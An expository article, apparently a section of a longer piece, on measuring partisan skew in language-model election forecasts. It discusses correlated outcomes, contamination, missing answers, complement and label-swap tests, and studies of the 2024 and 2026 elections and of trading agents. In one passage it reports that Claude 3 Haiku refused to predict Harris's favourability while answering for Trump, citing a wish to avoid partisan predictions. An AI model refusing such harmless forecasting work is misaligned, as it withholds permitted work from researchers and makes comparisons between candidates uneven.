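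The political estimate is also the least certain, because thousands of contracts can depend on a few events. When Le accounted for this, the standard errors were around 50 times larger than if every trade had been independent, and about half of the variation in b between groups of trades was noise. Political prices still stood out as too close to 50%, and the same pattern appeared on Polymarket. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the compression exists, but using 1.83 to correct prices in the next election would be risky.

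A market price's accuracy as a reference also depends on when the analyst reads it. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of this year's midterm elections, in which markets did no better than poll-based forecasts until near election day. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that the markets correctly predicted the Democratic victory. Days earlier, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) had relayed a Wall Street Journal report on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. These results are weak evidence about whether markets lean toward a party, because a few national results are a tiny sample for markets, as they are for models.

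### Seven states, one election

The figure of 784 assumes that the outcomes are independent, but election results are correlated. In 2024 the presidential race depended on seven battleground states. Nate Silver, who runs a well-known election model, wrote shortly before the vote that all seven were polling within a percentage point or two, and that "50-50 is the only responsible forecast".

Donald Trump then won all seven, as Axios' *Trump officially sweeps all 7 swing states* (2024) reported. A model that had followed Silver's advice and given Kamala Harris 50% in each state would have overstated the Democrats' chances by 50 points in all seven. An analyst who treated the states as independent would calculate from those forecasts that one candidate had only a 1 in 64 chance of winning them all, whichever candidate it was, and would conclude that the model had a strong pro-Democratic skew.

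The conclusion would be wrong because the states tend to move together. If polls underestimate a candidate in Michigan, they probably do so in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania too, for the same reasons. Good Morning America's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away* described a forecasting model that gave a 62% chance of a national polling error above two points, which is enough to tip every close state at once. Silver noted in *The 128 paths to the White House* that seven states can split in 128 ways, some much more likely than others. In the final simulations, a Trump sweep was the most common result, at 20%, and a Harris sweep came second, at 14%. The chance of a sweep by either side was therefore about one in three, compared with one in 64 if the states were independent tossups.

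The analyst would have reached the opposite conclusion from the 2020 election, when Joe Biden won six of the same seven states and narrowly lost North Carolina, according to KSL's *Trump wins Arizona, sweeping all seven battleground states, Edison Research says*. A forecaster who gave each party a 50% chance in every state would have seemed to lean 36 points toward the Republicans in 2020 and 50 points toward the Democrats in 2024.

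A standard formula gives the number of independent outcomes that n correlated ones are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0.5, the seven states are worth 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 independent outcomes. At that rate, collecting 784 would take 448 presidential elections.

The correlation also affects questions that resolve long after the election. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question, asked in September 2024, about whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. The answer depended heavily on who won in November, as did the answers to many other questions about policy in 2025. A forecaster who had simply assumed a Trump victory would have looked very skilled on all of them. One who had given both candidates an even chance would have seemed to lean toward Democratic policies across these questions, because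 of a single election result.

Analysts can treat all the questions that depend on one event as a single cluster when they calculate uncertainty. This keeps them from claiming too much, but it adds no information, and a test with only one election has only one cluster. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, with different starting dates, so that any one election affects only one of them.

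Comparing forecasts with market prices helps because the comparison doesn't depend on who won. On the evening of the 2024 election, contracts on a Trump win traded near 62 cents, which implied a chance of about 38% for Harris. A forecast of 50% for Harris was 50 points too high measured against the result, 12 points too high against the market, and about right against Silver's reading of the polls. A skew measured on a single election therefore depends mostly on the choice of reference. Even with market prices, the differences between model and market can be correlated across contests. If a model gives Harris five points more than the market in all seven states, the seven differences may reflect a single judgement about the polls, so the 32 comparisons should come from 32 separate contests.

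### Contamination

Few independent outcomes are available, so researchers may want to use old elections. But a model may have already learned from its training data the outcome it is asked to forecast, a problem called contamination.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe its effect with a simple equation:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

where w runs from 0, for no knowledge of the outcome, to 1, for perfect recall. A little knowledge goes a long way. The Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w), so a model with w = 0.5 already gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer.

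Contamination multiplies the signed error by 1 − w. If w is 0.5 on every question, a five-point skew will measure as 2.5 points. Contamination can also create a skew where there was none. Suppose each party wins 50 of 100 even races, and a model would forecast 50% in every race without contamination. If the model has partly memorized the Republican victories, with w = 0.2, but none of the Democratic ones, it will give the Democrat 40% in the races that the Republicans won and 50% in the rest. Its errors are +40 points in half the races and −50 in the other half, for an average of −5, so it appears to lean five points toward the Republicans.

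Spiro argues that contamination doesn't create a directional bias, because it only moves forecasts toward the truth. That holds when the model has memorized both sides' victories equally well, which may not always be the case. In Zhang and Stadie's equation, the distortion is largest for events that were surprising and that the training data covered heavily. A shock victory by one party fits that description much better than a string of expected wins by the other.

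Contamination is hard to detect. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie ran this kind of check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still failed the check. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff than about later months, so their forecasts get worse with time even when they remember no outcomes.

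The researchers propose two better tests for contamination. One looks for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually and a sudden jump would suggest that the model had memorized outcomes up to that date. The other compares the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. Both tests worked when the researchers planted leaked answers in one of two otherwise matching models. On leading models, the tests found one sign of contamination at a cutoff, and no significant contamination in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. An analyst could test partisan skew the same way, by checking whether it changes abruptly at the cutoff, although detecting a five-point jump would take even more outcomes than detecting a five-point skew.

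*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to forget what it knows fails because models can't reliably judge the date of their own knowledge. Published cutoffs are also inexact. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, but gave the correct date when told that its cutoff was a month later. They concede that it might have guessed. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

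Search tools can also leak information from after a question was written. Karkar and Chopra limited their news search to articles published before each question was written, but still found later articles among the results. Even when every page returned has the right date, the results can reveal what later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, though the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 riot at the Capitol.

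The choice of questions can reveal the answer. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can appear in a set of questions that resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known collection, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early. If the early resolutions in a test are mostly scandals and resignations in the governing party, any sensible forecast of them will have been too low, and the model will seem to favour the government.

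The safest approach is to collect forecasts before the events happen. This rules out every kind of contamination described here, but the analyst has to wait for 784 independent outcomes.

### Missing answers

Models don't give a usable forecast for every question, and the missing forecasts can distort the result. A chatbot trained to stay out of politics may decline to say who will win an election, and others give replies that the researchers' software can't read. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable forecasts on 1,152 of 1,502 recent questions (77%) and on 48 of the 64 political ones (75%), so its rate was about the same for politics as overall. But the other models answered nearly every question, and Li and colleagues warn that the failures "are not random across models".

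Missing answers create a false skew when a model is more likely to leave a question unanswered if its forecast would have favoured a particular side. Suppose a model would overstate the Democrats' chances by ten points on 32 questions and understate them by ten points on another 32. Its average error would be zero, so it has no skew. If it fails to answer half of the second group, the average error on the remaining 48 questions is 3.3 points in the Democrats' favour.

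When a model gives no forecast for a question, filling in 50% substitutes the analyst's forecast for the model's. Li and colleagues compare models using only the questions that both answered, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show what either model would have forecast on the questions it skipped. An analyst can at least count the missing forecasts separately for questions with positive and negative charge. If a model skips a third of one group and hardly any of the other, the skew in its remaining forecasts may come from the missing ones.

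## Can skew be detected before the outcome is known?

Collecting 784 independent outcomes can take decades, so a test that needs no outcomes would be very useful. The two candidates are complement pairs and label swaps. In a complement pair, a researcher asks a model for the chance of an event and, in a separate conversation, for the chance of its opposite, then checks whether the answers add up to 100%. In a label swap, the researcher asks who will win an invented contest, then asks again with the party or national labels exchanged and every other fact unchanged. Complement pairs are more common, but of the two tests, only label swaps can detect a partisan skew.

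### Sixty scenarios and sixteen models

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, shops, exercise routines, local policies and the like, and asked 16 models for the chance of success and the chance of failure in each. None of the scenarios concerns an election. In one, a student has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance that the student would pass and, when asked separately, a 20% chance that the student wouldn't. The benchmark scores each pair as

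score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

which here is 72 − 80 = −8 points. Cho and Koshiyama read a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. The models' average scores ran from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, were below zero, so the authors conclude that fourteen models are optimistic and two are pessimistic.

The score is a stable property of a model, whatever it measures. Changing the wording of the instructions or the randomness of the answers didn't change its sign in the models tested. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied almost five times as much between models as between languages. The effect disappeared on 15 control questions that state the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, because every model repeated the stated figure. The error therefore arises only when a model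 has to estimate a probability itself.

### Optimism or overclaiming?

Removing the brackets from the formula gives

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that gave the student a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of failing would also score −8, though its forecast would be far more pessimistic. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic. It measures the tendency to overstate the chance of "yes" (overclaiming) or understate it (underclaiming).

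As in the regression on political charge, let a be the overclaiming, but let s now be the model's optimism. If p is the true chance of success, then

P(success) = p + a + s

P(failure) = (100 − p) + a − s

The sum minus 100 is 2a because s cancels. GPT-5.4's average score of +10.0 therefore means that it overclaimed by about five points per question, and the score does not measure the model's optimism. The comparison of models before and after post-training has the same problem because it uses the same score.

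The failure questions mostly add a "not" to the success questions, but trouble with negation can't be the whole reason the answers don't add up to one, at least for small models. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tested three small models on 24 miniature worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes. They named both outcomes affirmatively, as in "the token is red" and "the token is blue". The answers still didn't add up to one, and the discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change caused by rewording a question without altering its meaning.

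Even the direction of the error can depend on how the researcher obtains the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the model Qwen3.8-27B about statements and their negations, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the two added up to 105% on average. When the researchers calculated them from the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word, they added up to 74%. Under OptimismBench's interpretation, the model would count as optimistic by the first method and pessimistic by the second.

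### The good side and the bad side

Cho and Koshiyama also split the score into a good-side component, P(success) − 50, and a bad-side component, P(failure) − 50. They count GPT-5.4-mini among their fourteen optimists, but note that it puts both answers above 50 and describe this as joint inflation rather than optimism. They describe Sonnet as underestimating opportunities while judging risks almost accurately.

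The split is useful because it keeps information that is lost in the sum. Half the difference between the two components is unaffected by overclaiming and equals the model's optimism plus the amount by which the true chance of success exceeds 50%, averaged over the scenarios. The first three columns below come from pilot runs on six models, and the last is calculated from them.

| | P(success) − 50 | P(failure) − 50 | Score | Half the difference |
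|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | +1.30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | +0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | −3.30 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | −3.75 |

Haiku and Gemini Pro, classed as optimistic, lean slightly further toward failure than Sonnet, which is classed as pessimistic. The gaps between these three are a point or less, so their order could easily change in a larger sample. The six models differ by only about five points in the last column, compared with 21 points in the score, so most of the difference between them comes from overclaiming.

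The last column measures optimism directly only if the scenarios' true chances of success average 50%, and nobody knows whether they do. The authors chose scenarios for which reasonable estimates lie anywhere between 20% and 80%, so a true average of 45% would not be surprising. Sonnet's average answers were 43.4% for success and 48.9% for failure. If the true averages were 45% and 55%, those answers would be too low by 1.6 and 6.1 points. Sonnet would then be mildly optimistic and would be underestimating risks, the opposite of the authors' description. Comparisons between models don't depend on the true average, because all of them answered the same scenarios, but whether any one model is optimistic or pessimistic does.

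### Coherent but partisan

The same algebra applies when the two outcomes are a Democratic and a Republican victory. A model that gives the Democrat 65% and the Republican 35% in an even race has a 15-point skew, but its complement score is zero because its answers add up to 100%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns both parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency. If the model had to trade at those prices, someone could sell it a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out only a dollar whoever won. Probability theorists call a set of bets with a guaranteed profit a Dutch book. Forecasts of 65% and 35% allow no Dutch book, so they are coherent even though they treat the parties unequally, unlike the incoherent pair of 60% forecasts.

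Consistency checks do find faults in models' forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested ten logical rules, including the complement rule, which says that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, violated that rule on 58% of the questions they took from forecasting platforms. They counted a violation when the answers were at least as inconsistent as 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 newer models about the next day's return on various stocks. They then calculated the largest profit that a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, could guarantee against each model. That profit varied about a hundredfold between models.

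Whether coherent models are also more accurate depends on the coherence check and the questions. In Andrews and Sarkar's data, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that violations of the complement rule had a correlation of 0.60 with the Brier score on platform questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, so on the news questions the less consistent models were, if anything, more accurate. Violations of a rule about conditional probabilities tracked the Brier score more closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. Incoherence can therefore be a warning of inaccuracy, but coherence does little to guarantee accuracy, since a model that answers 50% to every question passes the complement check.

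Scoring can't detect skew in forecasts such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win, and the conditional rules can miss it too. One rule requires the overall chance of a crash to equal the average of the chances under each winner, weighted by how likely each is to win. Suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning and the evidence supports a 10% chance of a crash whoever wins. A model gives 15% if the Democrats win, 5% if the Republicans do, and 10% overall. The weighted average is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10%, so the model satisfies the rule despite a large skew against the Democrats.

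### The label-swap score

Researchers can detect a directional error before the outcome is known only if they design the questions so that the correct probabilities must have a known average. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li and colleagues use items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies, so the three probabilities must average one third whichever label is right. Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, averaged 38%, which is about five points too high.

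A label swap does something similar for parties. Imagine an invented race in an evenly divided district, where Smith has raised more money and Jones is better known. The researcher asks for the chance that Smith wins, first with Smith as the Democrat and Jones as the Republican, and then, in a new conversation, with the labels exchanged. Nobody knows Smith's true chance, but it should be the same both times. The score is half the difference:

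swap score = ½ × [P(Smith wins as a Democrat) − P(Smith wins as a Republican)]

In the earlier notation, with s now the skew toward the Democrats, this is ½ × [(p + a + s) − (p + a − s)] = s. The unknown chance and the overclaiming both cancel. Here is how four models would score if Smith's true chance were 50%:

| | Smith (D) wins | Jones (R) wins | Smith (R) wins | Complement score | Swap score |
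|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Overclaims by 8 points | 58% | 58% | 58% | +16 | 0 |
| Favours Democrats by 15 points | 65% | 35% | 35% | 0 | +15 |
| Does both | 73% | 43% | 43% | +16 | +15 |

The complement score compares the first two columns, and the swap score compares the first and third. Averaging an answer with 100 minus its complement would correct the second model but leave the third unchanged.

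The swap needs few questions because its scores aren't affected by luck in how contests turn out. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across contests, which is within the range of OptimismBench's complement scores, 32 invented contests are enough to detect a five-point skew reliably. Invented contests also avoid contamination, because they have no outcomes for the model to have memorised.

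### What a fair swap requires

The hardest condition to meet is that the label must carry no real information about who will win. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so a model that assumes a midterm under a Republican president may be right to give the Democrat better than even odds in an otherwise even district. The researcher can control for this by stating the president's party and swapping it along with the candidates' labels, so that Smith always belongs to the party out of power. National labels are harder to control for. If the invented contest is a war between Russia and Ukraine, a difference between the two versions may reflect information about the two armies in the model's training data.

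The description also shouldn't reveal the odds. OptimismBench's control questions suggest that a model told the race is 50–50 will repeat that figure, hiding any skew.

Each version of a question needs its own conversation. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 of their questions about a stock into a single prompt, their main test model's incoherence almost disappeared. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes the same effect with complement pairs about dice, though that test also let the model reason before answering. A model given both versions of Smith's race could likewise make its answers match, but an ordinary user would give it only one.

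The order of the candidates' names can also affect the answer. In *FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of the 2024 presidential election, one simulated voter switched from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump when only the order of the candidates in the answer format changed. If the Democrat is always listed first, a preference for whichever name comes first will look like a preference for Democrats.

Finally, the researcher needs to know how much a model's answers change when only the wording does. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure is not evidence of gender bias on its own. Unlike a count of changed answers, the swap score has a sign, so random sensitivity to wording should largely average out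 over many contests. Testing a set of paraphrased contests would show how much of this sensitivity to expect. With a signed measure and a paraphrase baseline, Yang and colleagues did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

Even a fair swap detects only skew caused by the party label, so a score of zero wouldn't rule out other kinds. Suppose a model overrates the value of small donations. In real races it will favour whichever party relies on them more, but in the invented race Smith has the same donations under both labels, so the error cancels. The swap also bypasses the search tool, so it can't detect skew that comes from one-sided news.

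### Swaps so far

No published study seems to have swapped party or national labels in a forecasting question and compared the probabilities, though some have changed such labels in other tasks. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) reports that attaching the name of an Austrian party to a political statement changes whether models label it positive or negative. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) swaps the party labels of simulated voters while keeping twelve other traits fixed, and finds that the label affects how much the voters revise their opinions after reading a briefing. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) swaps the countries in accounts of historical events and asks models to judge the accounts.

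Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) come closest to the necessary design in *Poli-Bias*. They described invented violations of international law, swapped the aggressor and the victim, and had another model score how differently seven models treated the two versions. They set the scenarios in the future, used generic place names, ran the same swaps on fictional countries, and measured the effect of rewording only the opening sentence. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the control countries. But the models wrote legal analyses, and a model can defend one country more warmly than another without giving it a better chance of winning. One more question at the end of each scenario, asking for the probability that the aggressor achieves its aim, would test whether the models' forecasts are also uneven.

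## Do language models lean toward one party when they forecast politics?

Language models' forecasts leaned toward one party in several election studies, but not always the same party. Their forecasts were too favourable to the Democrats in the 2024 US presidential election and to the Republicans in the 2026 Senate races. Most of these studies measured predicted vote shares or poll results instead of probabilities of winning, and each covered only a few elections.

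Accuracy tests often include political questions, but they report Brier scores, which don't show which party the errors favor. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, along with summaries of recent news. On the main set, eleven of the twelve scored better on politics than on economics, and OpenAI's o3 had the best politics score, 0.12. Even with signed errors, the 80 or so political questions in that set would be too few to reveal a skew smaller than about 16 points. Li and colleagues scored two versions of Claude Opus on the same 64 political questions, and the newer version did worse, at 0.219 against 0.179. Either a 20-point partisan skew or ordinary misjudgement could account for that difference.

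### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 allow a fair test because no model could have learned the results in training. The survey company Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 Senate races. Verasight created 1,000 personas for each state. A persona is an identity that a prompt tells a model to adopt, such as a young independent voter in Iowa. Verasight matched the mix of personas to the 2024 election results and to national figures on party identification in 2026. It then used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate, and froze the forecasts five weeks before the election.

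The table compares these forecasts with polling averages from the same day. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | GPT-6-sol personas | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the margin | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Error left after removing the average | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

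The margin is the gap between the two parties' vote shares, so the personas put the Democrats' share about 2.9 points too low. The polls erred in the same direction by two thirds as much. Pollsters interview real people, so a language model's politics can't explain the polls' error. If the same causes affected both methods, the model and the way Verasight used it would account for only the remaining 1.9 points of error in the margin.

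These errors would greatly change a forecast of who wins. Suppose a race is really even and the final margin has a standard deviation of about six points. Moving the expected margin 5.7 points toward the Republican lowers the Democrat's chance of winning from 50% to 17%. Moving it 1.9 points lowers the chance to 38%.

The personas' errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Past elections are least informative about these groups, and Verasight had matched its personas to an election that the Republicans won. The 14 races took place on the same night, so they may count as little more than one observation of the lean. The returns were preliminary, and Verasight has a commercial interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people.

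Prediction markets may have leaned the same way as the polls. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives probabilities for four Democrats who won, as of the day before the election:

| | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% |

A model that matched the superforecasters in these races would have seemed to lean eight points toward the Democrats compared with Polymarket, even though it would have underestimated the Democrats compared with the results. However, Good Judgment chose these examples, and it says Polymarket was closer in Maine and Nebraska.

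The House result is even less useful for detecting skew. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reported that the Democrats were on course to win 255 to 260 seats. Every forecaster and market in that comparison had given them at least an 84% chance of a majority, so a forecast could lean several points toward either party and still look good.

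The sources a chatbot consults can change which party it predicts will win. In an informal test two weeks before the vote, Wheeler (2026, *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*) told ten chatbots to consult polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own election model, and all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without those sources, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. Wheeler asked for a winner instead of a probability, so the size of the shift is unknown. A chatbot's pick would have changed whether its probability moved from 49% to 51% or from 20% to 80%.

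### How popular were Harris and Trump?

The clearest lean toward the Democrats appears in predictions of voters' opinions of the candidates. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used a public collection of answers that about a dozen models gave nearly every day during the 2024 campaign. One prompt asked each model to predict the results of an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted. The model had to estimate the percentages of voters who would view Kamala Harris favourably, view her unfavourably, or skip the question. Another prompt asked the same about Donald Trump. The researchers compared the answers with five randomly chosen polls.

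All nine usable configurations (models with or without web access) overestimated Harris's favourable share. The paper's summary puts the error at 10–40%, which appears to mean percentage points. The median prediction was about 60%, or 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave well over 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro with web access came closest. The overestimate persisted when the researchers averaged the answers over seven days, so a few odd days didn't cause it.

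The models' forecasts must have got the balance between favourable and unfavourable views of Harris wrong, because their unfavourable shares for her were too low. If they had only underestimated how many voters would skip the question, both shares would have been too high.

For Trump, the errors were smaller, mostly 5–10% in the authors' summary, and their direction depended on the poll:

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | People surveyed | Predictions for Trump |
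|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 26–28 July | Adults | Too high |
| ABC News/Ipsos | 23–27 August | Adults | Too high |
| Quinnipiac | 23–27 August | Likely voters | Too low |
| Gallup | 16–28 September | Adults | Too low |
| CNN | 20–23 October | Registered voters | Too high |

ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac polled people on the same five days, but their results must have differed by about 15 points, because the predictions were about 10 to 15 points above ABC News/Ipsos and typically 5 to 8 points below Quinnipiac. This makes the party skew hard to measure. If a model overstates Harris's favourability by 12 points and understates Trump's by 6, its skew is half the difference between those errors, or 9 points toward the Democrats. If it overstates both by 12 points, it has no party skew and merely overstates how much voters like candidates. GPT-4o's figure for Harris was above 80%, so none of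 the five polls would close the gap.

None of these polls is an exit poll, and three surveyed adults whether or not they planned to vote. This mismatch could explain a few points of error, but hardly thirty.

Models that could search the web changed their answers more often, but they were no more accurate overall. This is surprising because a search during the campaign should have turned up current polls, and copying them would have removed most of the error.

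Some models refused to answer. Claude 3 Haiku predicted Trump's favourability but refused to predict Harris's, responding that it aimed "to avoid making partisan predictions". The forecasts for the two candidates therefore come from slightly different sets of models.

Parikh and colleagues say that the pattern "resembles" a left-leaning error but give three reasons for not calling it ideology. First, the models were predicting what the public thinks, so the errors may reflect skewed training data instead of the models' own preferences. Second, the errors were much larger for Harris than for Trump, which suggests that the models had less information about Harris, who had entered the race only that summer. Third, the size and direction of an error depend on which poll the prediction is compared with. The first reason isn't evidence against a skew, since a forecast can favour a party even if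 the model has no preference. The other two weaken the case for a general lean toward Democrats, because such a lean should have made the predicted ratings for Trump too low against most polls, not just two of the five.

These figures are predicted opinion shares, not probabilities of an event. A prediction that 60% of voters like Harris does not imply a 60% chance that she wins. The study is good evidence that the models' estimates of public opinion were skewed in one candidate's favour, and a reason to suspect that their election forecasts were too.

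### A map that looked like 2020

An earlier study, dated the day before the 2024 election, did produce chances of winning. In *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) asked a model for each candidate's vote share in every state. The prompt called the model an "impartial election prediction machine" and required a whole number from 0 to 100. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, so the researchers could see how likely it was to answer 47, 48, 49 and so on. They used these probabilities to calculate the chance that Harris's share would exceed Trump's in each state, then combined the states into an Electoral College forecast.

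The average result was 303 electoral votes for Harris and 235 for Trump, and Harris won in 95% of the simulated outcomes. Trump won the actual election. The 95% figure was too high regardless of who won, because the calculation treats the states as independent.

In the study, models generally favoured Democrats in swing states but not in safe ones. This pattern could appear even if the models treated every state the same way. If a model gave the Democrat two extra points everywhere, the predicted winner would change in the closest states but not in California or Alabama.

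Another possible explanation is that the model largely repeated the last election in its training data. Its total for Harris, 303 electoral votes, is exactly what she would have won if every state had voted as it did in 2020. (Joe Biden won 306 that year, but the census then shifted some electoral votes between states.) The match isn't proof, because a Harris win in North Carolina and a loss in Georgia would give the same total. But Bradshaw and colleagues note that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, long before Harris became the candidate. When asked to "predict" the 2020 election, their model was off by less than half a point per state on average, so it had clearly memorised those results.

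The model repeating old results can't explain everything the study found. The researchers also simulated hypothetical contests between five Democrats and five Republicans in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The model consistently favoured the Democrats, except against Trump in 2016, when his actual victory was in its training data. Most of these contests never took place, so the forecasts' errors can't be measured, but a consistent preference across so many pairings suggests a Democratic lean.

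### Opposite leans in the same race

Later simulations have found that the lean varies by model. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) simulated South Korea's 2025 presidential election with two models of similar size, using electorates built from census data. Qwen3 predicted 61.3% for the progressive candidate, Lee, and 38.7% for the conservative, Kim. EXAONE, a model trained mainly for Korean, predicted 41.6% for Lee and 58.4% for Kim. The paper reports that Qwen3 erred by 11.8 points in Lee's favour and EXAONE by 17.2 points in Kim's.

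Those errors are too large because the predictions split 100% of the vote between Lee and Kim, while the results they are measured against leave room for other candidates. Subtracting the errors from the predictions gives actual vote shares of 49.5% for Lee and 41.2% for Kim, so Lee won 54.6% of the votes cast for the two. Measured against that share, Qwen3 leaned 6.7 points toward Lee and EXAONE leaned 13.0 points toward Kim, about twice as far. The models still disagree about who would win.

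Both models were given the same election and simulation, so the 20-point gap between them must come from the models, though not necessarily from their politics. Qwen3's average error across five Korean elections was 6.5 points, so an error of 6.7 points in one race is typical for it.

A small overall error can also hide large errors about particular voters. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had two models imitate thousands of real respondents to American election surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020. Claude's overall Democratic share was never off by more than 3.1 points, but its errors for large groups reached 10.8 points. In every election, both models underestimated the Democratic share among men and among voters with no more than a high-school education. The models repeated the same mistakes about the same voters when asked again. A forecast from such a model could look balanced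 nationally but lean toward the Republicans in a state with many voters from these groups. However, the elections were all in the past, so the models may have memorised some of the results.

### Trading agents that lost track of the date

Some errors look partisan but have a simpler cause. In Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, a political scientist describes building, around the start of 2026, an agent to find good bets on Kalshi. The agent collected political contracts and searched a large news database for relevant articles. Claude models then estimated the probability of each event, and a dashboard ranked the contracts by expected gain.

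The top bet was that the Republicans would win both the House and the Senate in 2026. The market price was 20%, and the agent gave 52.9%. This is a 33-point lean toward the Republicans relative to the market, but the agent had probably confused the 2026 elections with those of 2024, when the Republicans did win both chambers. Its explanation included the statement "my evidence tells me that these elections already occurred and the Republicans won".

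The agent made the same kind of mistake where party was irrelevant. It gave Tim Cook almost no chance of stepping down as Apple's chief executive before 2027, based on the false premise that only a few days remained, when there was a whole year left. The author fixed most of these problems by stating today's date in the prompt and reminding the agent to use current information.

Besides the problem of old information, the agent gave Britain's Labour party a 4.1% chance of winning the next general election, when the market gave it about 25%. The author's best guess is that the model relied on Labour's poor polling without accounting for how the British voting system helps large parties, though the low forecast could look like a lean to the right. When asked separately, GPT-5.2 used many of the same facts but also mentioned the voting system and the long time until the election.

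These examples show how such errors arise, but they can't be used to estimate how common the errors are. The dashboard listed the agent's largest disagreements with the market first, so its worst mistakes were the easiest to find.

A second experiment, on the Texas primaries of March 2026, produced similar problems. According to Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas*, a team of agents modelled on Alur and colleagues' system took so long to research bets that it missed most opportunities. Some of the agents' arguments were also far-fetched. One agent recommended betting on Trump's impeachment because it reasoned that the Democratic Senate nomination in Texas would shift control of the Senate. Another argued that a win for Ken Paxton in the Republican primary would prolong a government shutdown. Both arguments greatly exaggerate the importance of one primary, a fault that an observer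 could easily mistake for hostility to Trump in the case of the impeachment bet.

Two political scientists using their own statistical model and a dashboard built with Claude Code made a 24% return that night. The contrast is better evidence about speed and expertise than about skew.

### Political lean, skewed sources or old information?

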